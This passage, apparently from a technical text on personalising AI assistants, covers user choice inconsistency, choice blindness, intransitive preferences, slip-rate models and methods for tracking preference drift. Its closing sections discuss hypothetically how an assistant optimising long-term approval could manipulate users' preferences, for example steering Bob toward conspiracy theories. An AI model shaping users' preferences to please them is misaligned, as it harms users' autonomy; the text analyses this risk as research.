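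### The limit on accuracy

Inconsistency limits how well any system can predict a user's picks, and repeated pairs give an estimate of that limit. Suppose the user picks A over B with probability p each time she sees the pair, and the two showings are independent. She picks A both times with probability p² and B both times with probability (1 − p)², so the test–retest agreement is

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

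*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, reports that people who compared the same pairs of replies again after three days chose the same reply 68% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.68 gives p(1 − p) = 0.16, so p is 0.80. (The other solution, 0.20, describes the same user with A and B exchanged.) The best strategy is to always predict the option the user usually picks, which is right 80% of the time, so no predictor can be expected to exceed about 80% on such pairs, however much data it has.

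The 80% limit assumes that p is the same for every pair. If p varies, the limit is lower. In the extreme case, users are certain about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin on the other 64%. They would agree with themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, or 68% of pairs overall. The best predictor would be right equally often, so its limit would also be 68%. Self-agreement of 68% is therefore compatible with any limit from 68% to 80%.

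Memory makes the limit look higher than it is. Suppose users pick their preferred option 70% of the time, so the true limit is 70%, but they remember a third of their first picks and repeat them. Agreement rises from 58% to 72%, and the formula gives a limit of 83%. A longer gap between showings reduces this problem, but it also leaves more time for users or their circumstances to change, which makes the limit look too low. If users pick their preferred option 90% of the time but switch preferences on a fifth of the pairs between showings, agreement is only 69%. The formula then gives a limit of 81%, although a predictor that kept up with the changes would be right 90% of the time.

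The 68% estimate is also rough, because it comes from only 75 comparisons by ten people. Its 95% interval runs from about 57% to 78%, even if each person's answers are treated as independent. The formula converts those limits to 68% and 87%. Participants could also answer "about the same", and the study counted a reply as repeated only if the participant preferred it both times, so a strict forced choice might have produced slightly more agreement.

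Accuracy figures are hard to judge without such an estimate. The best personalised models described earlier predicted 62% to 65% of new users' choices on PRISM. That would be poor if the limit were 95% and quite good if it were 70%.

### What slips do to an estimate

Suppose a user prefers the shorter reply 75% of the time, and the system records the opposite choice for 10% of her picks. It then records the shorter reply in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of cases. The weight that fits a 75% preference is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, but the weight that fits 70% is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, so the system underestimates how much she cares about length. Collecting more picks with the same 10% error rate won't correct this, because the estimate will only get closer to 0.85.

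Strong preferences lose a larger share of their weight. A 95% preference appears as 86%, which lowers its weight from 2.94 to 1.82, a loss of 38% compared with 23% for the milder preference. A user who would never willingly pick the longer reply still appears to pick it 10% of the time, so her estimated weight can't rise above about 2.20. The system therefore underestimates the difference between strong and mild preferences. When a request brings the two into conflict, it may give too little priority to what the user cares about most.

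Despite slips of this kind, the option the user prefers still wins more often in a long record, as long as fewer than half of the picks are wrong and the errors are unrelated to the content. In a short record, even one slip can matter. For example, it would turn 9 picks of the shorter reply out of 12 into 8, which lowers the unpenalised weight from 1.10 to 0.69.

### Choice blindness

Users may not notice if a system records the wrong pick. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested a similar situation in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of each person's 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs, so participants were holding the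 one they had rejected.

Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped rounds (13%). Including swaps they mentioned later, they detected no more than 26%. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to look than when they had two or five seconds, but the similarity of the faces made no difference. Their reasons for swapped choices were as confident and detailed as their reasons for real ones. Some participants praised features that only the face in their hand had, while others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

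In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with replies from a chatbot. Fifty paid crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs. After some picks, participants saw a new page with one reply, described as their selection, and a request to justify it. On four of the 20 rounds, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants failed to report the swap in 182 of 200 cases, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

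This doesn't mean that 91% of the choices reflected no preference. Wu sorted the justifications by what they referred to. In 21% of swapped rounds, the participant cited content from the reply they had rejected. In 34.5%, the justification matched the reply they had originally chosen, although they didn't object to the swap. In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague to match to either reply. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2025 study that measured people's pupils, likewise argues that some people register a swap without reporting it.

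The study was small, and its participants were paid to judge unfamiliar replies to other people's questions. They may have assumed that the page was correct, and they could no longer see the two replies side by side. Someone choosing between answers to her own question might notice the swap more often. The clicks were correct and the swap came afterwards, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people pick the wrong reply. It implies that, in a system that learns from picks, a confirmation page will catch few slips and users' explanations of their picks may be invented.

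### Wrong labels that accuracy doesn't reveal

Wu also tested how wrong records affect a reward model by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a share of a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons before training. The smaller of two models lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on test pairs with 10% of the labels swapped, and 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one.

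The logistic model predicts much of this. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, and random errors mostly shrink the score differences without changing their direction, just as they shrank the weight from 1.10 to 0.85. Shrinking alone would not affect an assistant that always gave the highest-scoring reply, but the rankings changed too. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked about 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the version trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably occur whenever a model is retrained on slightly different data.

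Errors did more harm when Wu concentrated them on close pairs. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences reversed the smaller model's order on 40% of test pairs, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences reversed it on 23%. Wu connects this to near-indifference, because chatbots were easier to mislead about their earlier choices when their preference was weak. However, a hesitant user would pick the "wrong" reply on about half of the close pairs. The experiment swapped all of them, which is closer to a systematic bias than to indecision.

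Wu then used the models to choose the best of up to 64 replies. When half the training labels were wrong, the chosen reply was no better than a random one, according to the model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so those scores alone would have wrongly suggested that its choices were improving.

A personal system has less protection, because the picks it holds back for testing contain the same kinds of slips as the rest. If a user's true preference is 75% and the record shows 70%, a model that predicts 70% will look calibrated on the held-back picks. The system can detect this error only if it has independent evidence of how often the user slips.

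### Choices that go in a circle

If a user picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can match all three picks. Such a cycle can easily arise by chance, so it doesn't necessarily mean that her preferences make no sense. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, a user who follows the logistic model exactly and compares each pair once will produce a cycle 13% of the time. If she likes all three equally, the figure is 25%.

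In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles in people's preferences that chance could not explain. He showed people every pair from a set of five gambles, 20 times each, and asked them to choose one gamble from each pair. He counted a gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more often, and reported that some people had cyclic preferences.

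Tversky's explanation was that people may compare options on one feature and ignore small differences on another. The same could happen with text. Suppose replies A, B and C have 100, 150 and 200 words, and the longer ones are more thorough. A user might ignore a difference of 50 words and pick the more thorough reply, so she prefers B to A and C to B. But she notices that C is twice as long as A, and prefers A to C because A is shorter. Repeating the questions would not remove this cycle, because random error doesn't cause it.

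Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most apparent cycles have a simpler explanation. They describe a dissertation adviser who meets a student three times a week. Over many meetings, she chooses location A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. But she is just picking the place closest to where she teaches that day, which is near A on Mondays, near B on Wednesdays and near C on Fridays. Her preferences form an ordinary ranking on each day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines the days.

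If a person always has some ranking in mind but the ranking varies, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

and the same must hold however the three letters are rearranged. For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just allowed. Another adviser in their example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices form a neat ranking, but the sum is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Violations were no more common than chance would produce.

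Passing the test doesn't prove that cycles are absent. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of a person who makes all three comparisons in each of 100 sessions. In 66 sessions she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three choices. Every session contains a cycle, yet the sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which passes the test. Birnbaum therefore recommends analysing the pattern of choices within each session, because averages hide it, but he agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak.

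Later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have had mixed results. *Risky decision making* reports that recent replications did not find his cyclic pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many people's majority choices formed cycles, in ways their model predicted. But the adviser's majority choices also form a cycle, so such cycles alone don't show that anyone held cyclic preferences at a single moment.

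Cycles can also come from combining different people's choices. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that human evaluators were often inconsistent when they compared complex AI replies. Different evaluators saw the two orders of each pair so that nobody could rely on memory. Some of the inconsistency may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

The adviser is the most useful of these cases for someone building a preference model. With one score per location, the logistic model would fit her record best by giving all three the same score, so it would predict 50% for every pair. Always guessing her majority choice would be right 67% of the time, and a model that included the day of the week would be right every time. The formula for the accuracy limit would not reveal this, because if the repeated questions fell on random days, her agreement would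 be 56% and the apparent limit 67%. Before a designer replaces scores with a model that allows cycles, it makes sense to check whether the user's picks depend on the time, the device or the type of request.

### Adding a slip rate to the model

A system can allow for slips by adding a slip rate, ε, to the logistic formula:

P(recorded pick is A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × logistic(w · d)

If ε is 0.1 and the shorter reply is recorded as the pick 70% of the time, the formula gives a true preference of (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80, or 75%. Including ε also limits the influence of any one pick. Under the ordinary model, picking a reply that scores 5 points lower carries a penalty of 5.0, which can change the weights a lot. With ε at 0.05, the penalty is 2.9.

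ε is hard to estimate. Birnbaum uses a model in which each person has a fixed preference during a session and slips with probability e on each showing, so the chance of a reversal is 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18% would imply a slip rate of 10%. If every user had a firm preference about every pair, the 32% of picks that changed after three days would imply a slip rate of 20%. But the same 32% would also be expected if users never slipped and their actual preferences led them to choose the preferred reply in each pair only 80% of the time. Repeating the same pairs can't show which explanation is right.

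A system could estimate how often a user chooses by mistake by including a few easy pairs, in which one output is plainly broken. Users should almost never choose the broken output on purpose, so those choices are probably slips. Ten such pairs are too few to estimate one person's slip rate, because someone who slips 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. It is more practical to estimate a typical rate from many users and apply it to each of them. That estimate may be too low for harder pairs, since users may slip less when the difference is hard to miss.

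A model with a slip rate can count real exceptions as slips. If a user prefers watercolours except for diagrams, and the model has no feature for diagrams, it may treat her diagram choices as slips. A cluster of supposed slips on one type of request is a sign that the model lacks a feature.

### Weighting picks by stated strength

If the interface asks how strongly the user prefers her choice, the system can give more weight to strong preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". If the agreement formula applies within each group, the picks matched the participant's usual choice about 85% and 71% of the time. A "much better" pick would then provide about twice as much evidence as a "slightly better" one, measured in log odds. But these figures come from only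 46 "much better" and 29 "slightly better" choices, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a smaller effect in a larger dataset, HelpSteer3, in which several annotators judged each pair of replies and reported how strongly they preferred one. When some annotators reported stronger preferences, another annotator was more likely to choose the same reply, but only by 3.65 percentage points. This measures agreement between people rather than one person's consistency, and someone can have a strong preference that nobody shares. Still, the result is a reason to give strong picks modestly more weight and to use each system's own repeated questions to check whether stated strength predicts stable choices.

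### Asking again

Repeating a question helps if the user has a preference. Someone who picks her preferred reply 80% of the time will pick it in at least two of three independent showings 90% of the time. For someone who picks it 55% of the time, the figure is only 57%. Showing a pair three times also uses two questions that could have gone to new pairs, so it is better to repeat only the questions whose answers have a large effect on the estimate.

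*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to fit repeats into a session. Each of its eight annotators judged about 40 pairs of replies. Three of these repeated an earlier pair with the sides reversed, after at least a dozen other items. Two more pairs contained the same reply twice, to check that people were paying attention. Annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the question, and never moved by more than one point out of five. But they were judging how similar the replies were, and people may be less consistent about which reply they prefer. In a preference task, pairs of identical replies would instead show whether the user favours one side.

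Repeating a question within the same session mainly reveals slips and near-indifference, while repeating it on another day or during another kind of task also reveals the effect of context.

Researchers sometimes repeat questions and give more weight to people who answer them consistently. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to people's social preferences, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant. More consistent participants count for more in the overall score, although the weighting doesn't alter the predictions for any individual. This approach assumes that less consistent people differ from others only in how noisy their answers are. But in Ghafouri and colleagues' harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly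 everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Consistent choices don't guarantee that a user's preferences have been measured well. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, supportive. Each could answer the same way every time, and a system that ignored the difference would still misread them.

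### Showing users their contradictions

A system can also show the user two conflicting picks and ask about them. She might say that one was a mistake, that she has no preference, or that she wants short replies at work and longer ones at home. A statistical model couldn't infer that last answer from the two picks alone.

Choice blindness is a reason to be careful with a user's explanations of her choices. Participants in both experiments explained choices they hadn't made, so a user may also give a tidy explanation for two inconsistent picks even if she had no reason for them. Asking her to explain may even create a preference. Wu cites later research by Johansson and colleagues in which people's false beliefs about which face they had chosen influenced their later choices. A message such as "You usually prefer short replies" could have a similar effect, especially on a user who is nearly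 indifferent.

Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose, which at least prevents them from fitting the criteria to the pick. When two choices already contradict each other, the system should show both original pairs in full, without saying which answer it expects, and let the user choose again or answer "it depends" or "no preference". If she gives a reason, the system can test it on new pairs. For example, if she says she wants short replies at work, the system can show her short and long replies to new work requests. If she doesn't pick the short ones, the system should go by her picks rather than her stated reason.

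## When a user's preferences change

A user who chose short replies in spring may want longer ones by autumn because she has started a harder job. This lasting change in what she prefers is called drift. A system has to distinguish drift from mistaken choices, or it will either dismiss her new choices as mistakes and keep giving her replies she no longer wants, or treat every mistake as a change in preference and keep discarding estimates that were right.

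### Telling drift from noise

One reversed choice is weak evidence that a user's preference has changed. A user who picks her preferred reply 80% of the time will reverse her choice on 32% of repeated pairs even if her preference stays the same. If she switches to preferring the other reply just as strongly, she will reverse her choice on 68% of them, so a reversal is only about twice as likely after a change. If 5% of users switch in this way between the two showings, the probability that a user has switched rises from 5% to 10% after a reversal.

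Repeating pairs at different intervals gives better evidence of whether preferences have changed. Once users have forgotten their first answers, noise causes about as many reversals after a week as after six months, while drift in their preferences causes more as the gap grows. If users make the same choice 68% of the time after a week and 60% after six months, noise alone doesn't explain the drop.

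A system can also fit one set of weights to each period and check whether two sets explain the picks better than one:

G = 2 × [ln L(w₁; first period) + ln L(w₂; second period) − ln L(w; both periods)]

With one weight and no real change in the user's preference, G exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose a user picks the shorter reply 18 times out of 24 in spring and 12 times out of 24 in autumn. G is 3.2, below 3.84, so the fall from 75% to 50% could plausibly be chance. With twice as many choices in each period and the same percentages, G would be 6.5, above 3.84.

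### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used both approaches on a moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and sessions were about two days apart on average. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

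Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and sides in a new order each time. For each person and pair, the researchers calculated

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the pair

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. This measure understates inconsistency, because someone who answered the same question ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer only 38% of the time on average. The measure also combines repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions, so it can't separate noise from drift.

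People were least consistent on the pairs they found hardest. People who relied on more features or took longer to answer were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the reversals were not just noise. However, the logistic model also predicts more reversals on close pairs, even for someone whose priorities never change.

To look for changes in priorities, the researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each session. They had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs, and corrected their agreement for chance:

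model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their chance-corrected agreement is 0.6. Models fitted to only 60 picks will disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences haven't changed. But that error doesn't depend on the time between sessions, so the fall in agreement as the gap grew is better evidence of drift. The relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12), and people who left longer gaps may have differed in other ways.

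The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure. This left 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. When they trained a neural network on 80% of one person's choices and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 points higher for the unstable group. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices had a gap of 5 points, but it made more errors in every group than the models trained on one person.

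Drift may not be the cause of the 16-point gap, since noisy choices are hard to predict even when the underlying preference is fixed. To test for drift more directly, the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, errors in the unstable group rose significantly with the number of choices made since training.

### Legitimate and arbitrary change

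Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow legitimate changes in a user's preferences, such as a judgement that develops with experience and reflection, and ignore arbitrary changes, such as the effects of tiredness or poor attention.

The people who answered repeated pairs most consistently came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have grown tired and looked only at the features that mattered most to them, or they may have been constructing a preference as they went and worked out that the other features didn't matter. Either process could produce the same choices, so more choices of the same kind would not show which one occurred. Timing might help a little, because tiredness should build up within a session and wear off before the next, while a considered change should last.

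Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons. Because of choice blindness, a system would still need to check those reasons against new pairs.

A user's preferences can also change legitimately while their taste stays the same. In a field study reported in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people often revised their ratings of a chatbot's replies after acting on them, especially for accuracy and relevance. They had learned something about the reply that they couldn't have known when they first rated it.

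### Discounting old choices

The simplest way to follow a changing preference is to give older picks less weight. If n is the number of the latest pick and λ is the discount per pick, the system minimises

J(w) = −Σ λ^(n − i) ln logistic(w · d_i) + |w|² / (2τ²)

With λ at 0.95, the latest pick counts in full, the one before it counts 95%, and a pick 14 places back counts 49%.

Discounting limits the fit to about the precision of an ordinary fit to (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) picks, however long the record. That is 39 picks when λ is 0.95. For a user who picks the shorter reply 75% of the time, the standard error without a prior settles at 1/√(39 × 0.1875), or 0.37. Even after 10,000 picks, the 95% interval for that percentage would run from 59% to 86%.

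The table shows the trade-off for this user, and its last column gives the number of new picks needed to outweigh a long record of old ones. If her preference for short replies flipped to 25%, the system would keep favouring them until she had made that many new picks.

| Discount per pick | Equivalent number of picks | Standard error | New picks needed to outweigh the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 0.53 | 7 |
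| 0.95 | 39 | 0.37 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.16 | 69 |
| None, after 200 picks | 200 | 0.16 | 201 |

A designer can choose λ by testing how well different values predict each user's next pick from their earlier ones, and keeping the value that predicts best across many users. With that value, the preference estimates will still adapt too slowly for users whose tastes change quickly and be too noisy for users whose tastes don't.

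Discounting old evidence with each pick has two further problems. It doesn't account for time, so when a user returns after a year away, her old picks count as much as they did when she left. It also erases evidence that nothing has contradicted. If the two options in each of the last 100 pairs were equally formal, the earlier evidence about formality has shrunk to 0.6% of its original weight, and the estimate drifts back to the prior.

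Discounting by the day solves the first problem, but different preferences need different rates. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that stores users' stated preferences in three layers. After t days without confirmation, the assistant multiplies its confidence in a preference by e^(−γt), then applies a learned adjustment. The rate γ is 0.01 for stable preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a project or subject, and 0.5 for passing goals. After nine days, the factor is 91% for a stable preference, 41% for one tied to a project and 1% for a passing goal. When the researchers let training set the three rates, they converged on a single value and the assistant followed genuine changes in preference less often.

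### Letting the weights follow a random walk

Another approach is to build change into the model. In a random walk, each weight moves by a small random amount every day:

w_t = w_(t−1) + e_t, where e_t ~ Normal(0, q)

If q is 0.002, a weight typically moves by about 0.85 in a year. For a single feature, the system can update its estimate w and variance V after each pick as follows:

V⁻ = V + q × (days since the last pick)

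1/V_new = 1/V⁻ + p(1 − p)d²

w_new = w + V_new × (y − p) × d

Here p is the predicted chance that the user picks reply A, and y is 1 if she picks it and 0 if she doesn't. The first line increases the system's uncertainty as time passes. The other two lines are a one-step Laplace approximation.

Suppose a user's weight on brevity is 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If she picks a longer reply the next day, the weight falls by 0.07. After 90 days away, the standard deviation has grown to 0.52, and the same choice lowers the weight by 0.19.

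Unlike discounting, a random walk leaves the estimate for an untested feature unchanged and only widens its uncertainty. The designer can also give each feature its own q, so that the estimate changes slowly for a preference for metric units and faster for a preference about tone. A large q still makes the estimate jumpy, and a small one makes it slow to adjust. The random walk also assumes that preferences change in many small steps, so the estimate lags when one changes suddenly.

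### Detecting a break

To detect a sudden change, a system can look for a date that divides the record into two periods with different weights. It could calculate G for every possible date and take the highest value. The threshold then has to be well above 3.84, because the highest of many values will often exceed 3.84 by chance.

A Bayesian version averages over the dates instead:

odds of a break = prior odds × (average likelihood with a break / likelihood without one)

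Suppose a user sees the same pair eight times over several months and answers AAAABBBB. The system compares two explanations. In the first, she has no preference and picks each option half the time. In the second, she went from picking A 80% of the time to picking it 20% of the time at some unknown point. The answers are about 10 times as likely under the second explanation. If the prior probability of such a change was 5%, the answers raise it to 35%. If she had answered ABABBABA, which contains as many As, the answers would be 3.6 times as likely under the first explanation.

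After detecting a change in preferences, the system can drop the earlier picks or give them much less weight. A false alarm then makes predictions worse, because it discards picks that were still accurate. Hossain and colleagues compare their method with a standard one, Bayesian changepoint detection, which avoids an all-or-nothing decision. It assigns a probability to each possible length of time since the last change and averages the predictions using those probabilities as weights.

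### Separate profiles for separate contexts

A user's preferences may appear to drift when only her activities have changed. Suppose she picks the shorter reply 75% of the time at work and 25% of the time at home. If she makes 80% of her choices at work in spring and 20% in autumn, her overall rate falls from 65% to 35%, although neither preference has changed. A profile that discounts older choices would move from one average to the other and suit her poorly in both places.

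The remedy is to add an adjustment for each context c:

P(A over B) = logistic((w + u_c) · d), where u_c ~ Normal(0, τ_c²)

Every pick updates the shared weights, w, but only picks in a given context update that context's adjustment, u_c. The prior keeps each adjustment near zero until its context has enough picks to support a larger one. Splitting the record into separate profiles makes the estimates less precise. With 48 picks in one profile, the standard error for a 75% preference is 0.33, but with two profiles of 24 picks each, it rises to 0.47 in each profile.

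When a user contradicts an earlier preference, Hossain and colleagues' assistant can limit the old preference to a particular context instead of replacing it. For example, if a user asks for brevity in a short daily meeting, the assistant keeps her preference for detail in design reviews. In simulated conversations where the right response to a change of context was usually to narrow the preference, the assistant narrowed it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a version that always let the new statement replace the old one. But when preferences changed suddenly, the assistant did no better than a simple method that favours the most recent statements.

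The same pattern appeared in their results on *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether an assistant keeps relying on a preference the user no longer holds. The simple method scored 0.79 on revising beliefs and 0.58 on resolving contradictions, while their assistant scored 0.78 and 0.72.

### Updating as feedback arrives

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) presents an agent called PAHF that keeps written notes on each user. It asks a question when its notes don't cover a request, acts on the answer, and rewrites the notes if the user corrects it afterwards. In the paper's example, the agent learns that Kate likes Coke, and she later tells it that she prefers tea when sleepy. Her taste then shifts to coffee. The agent brings tea without asking, because its notes seem to cover the request, and it learns of the change only when she corrects it.

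The researchers prove that an agent that receives no corrections can keep making mistakes for as long as it is used. An agent that updates after its first error makes at most about one mistake per change of preference. The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action. If the user's picks were noisy, an agent following the same rule would rewrite a correct note after every mistaken pick.

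They tested the agent on 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated online shoppers. Language models played the users, but a fixed set of rules judged the shoppers' purchases. To simulate drift, they replaced each user's profile with a new version and repeated the training tasks. The table shows the agent's success rate on new tasks without feedback, before and after the change.

| What the agent could use | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
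|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up worse than one with no memory, because its outdated notes gave it no reason to ask. Corrections accounted for nearly all of PAHF's recovery, and the half-point advantage from adding questions is within the margin of error. The results provide little evidence about slow drift, since every profile changed at once and the agents then had a full round of training on the new one.

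PREFER, from Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, simulates more gradual drift. It summarises product reviews and learns which aspects, such as scent or packaging, a user wants to read about. The user's profile is a list of weights that add up to 1. After each summary, the system gets a score from 0 to 1 and updates the weight on each aspect k:

new w_k ∝ w_k × exp(η × f × z_k)

Here f is the score minus the user's recent average, z_k is the share of the selected reviews devoted to aspect k, and η is the step size. If scent and one other aspect each start with a weight of 0.5, 80% of the selection is about scent, f is 0.3 and η is 1, the weight on scent rises to 0.54.

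Roy and colleagues measure drift by adding up the absolute changes in the true weights from one round to the next. A complete move from one aspect to another gives a total of 2. Their guarantee on the system's performance weakens as this total grows. In the experiment, a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect to another at a constant rate over a fixed number of rounds, and the system followed with a delay. A version that always selected the reviews with the highest estimated value recovered poorly, while one that selected partly at random shifted towards the new interest. A system that rarely shows reviews about scent gets little feedback on whether the user has become interested in it.

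Both systems act on feedback as it comes in. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, add a decision about whether a piece of evidence should affect the stored profile at all. Their method, CORE, can commit the evidence, defer it or ignore it. If b(v) is the current probability that the user has preference v, committed evidence changes it as follows:

new b(v) ∝ b(v) × exp(g × Δ(v))

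Δ(v) is the support for v in the latest message. g is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how relevant and clear the evidence is, whether it conflicts with the profile, and how certain the profile was. Suppose the profile gives a 20% chance that the user prefers detailed replies, and a new message favours detail by 1.5. The probability stays at 20% if g is 0, and rises to 35% if g is 0.5 or 53% if g is 1.

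CORE shows that if misleading hints keep pointing the same way, a system that commits all of them will eventually lose a correct preference. But CORE's more cautious approach may miss a slow change if each hint is too weak to commit on its own, because it doesn't store deferred evidence once that evidence has left the conversation. The assistant described by Hossain and colleagues keeps deferred evidence for about two weeks without using it, in case something confirms it.

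### Changes the system helps to cause

A profile determines much of what a user sees, and what she sees affects her later choices. Suppose 90% of the images a system shows her are watercolours, and she likes one image in ten whatever the medium. Then 90% of her likes will be for watercolours. If the system counts likes without allowing for what it showed, it will find a strong preference that doesn't exist and show her even more watercolours. Forced choices reduce this problem, since a choice between two watercolours isn't evidence of a preference for the medium. But if most pairs contain only watercolours, the system won't detect when she gets tired of them. Including some pairs generated without the profile addresses both problems.

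A researcher can't tell from those pairs whether the system has changed the user's taste. People sometimes come to like an option more because they chose it, and they may get used to what they see every day. To measure the system's effect, the researcher could switch steering off for randomly selected users and compare how the two groups' choices on the same unsteered pairs change over several months. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues without data that users may not notice this kind of loop, because the assistant can seem more helpful as its replies depend less on their current message.

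### Which self should count

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when they conflict. The question is harder if the system can influence those preferences. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, and she might end up content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

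Their model gives each outcome a value R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Both the system's actions and other events can change θ. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who starts out disliking them. The first showing is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, so every later showing is worth +100. If the system adds up the value Bob places on each showing at the time, the total is positive from the third step onwards. Bob would never want to be shown conspiracy theories before his conversion, but would always want it afterwards.

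Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. In the table, θ_0 is the person's initial state of mind, θ_t is their state at step t, and θ_H is their final state.

| Rule | State of mind used to judge each step | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | θ_t, the person at that moment | It rewards changing people so that they are easier to please, as with Bob. |
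| Final reward | θ_H, the person at the end | Manipulation counts as success if the person ends up approving of it. |
| Initial reward | θ_0, the person at the start | It can lock people into old views, or hold them to an ambition that makes them miserable. |
| Natural shifts reward | The states the person would have passed through without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward harmful influence. |
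| Constrained real-time reward | θ_t, but the system may not alter how the person would have changed anyway | It may allow the system to do almost nothing. |
| Myopic reward | θ_t, looking only one step ahead | It can favour clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later, and it limits what the system can do. |
| Privileged reward | θ*, one state chosen as the right one | Somebody has to decide which state is right, and pursuing its goals can still change the person. |
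| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | The system may act only if all of them prefer the result to inaction, which may rule out everything useful. |

The objection to initial reward comes from a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that optimized for his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

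Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive answer. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people without a theory of which wishes count still manage to help friends whose wishes change. One objection is that some of their examples depend on extreme values, such as Bob's −100 and +100. People seldom have such sharply conflicting preferences about the length of replies, and a wrong guess is easy to undo.

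Even so, the technical settings of a preference system favour either the user's earlier preferences or her later ones. If her profile never changes after setup, the system scores today's replies against her initial preferences. Heavily discounting older choices favours her current preferences, including any that the system has encouraged. Regular updates don't solve this, because a user whose taste the system has changed may sincerely confirm the new taste each time it asks. A separate design choice, training the system to maximise her approval over many interactions, creates the incentive to change her preferences deliberately. A system that only uses past picks to choose the next reply has no such long-term goal, although it can still narrow what she sees.

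## Changing the model's outputs to fit the learned preference

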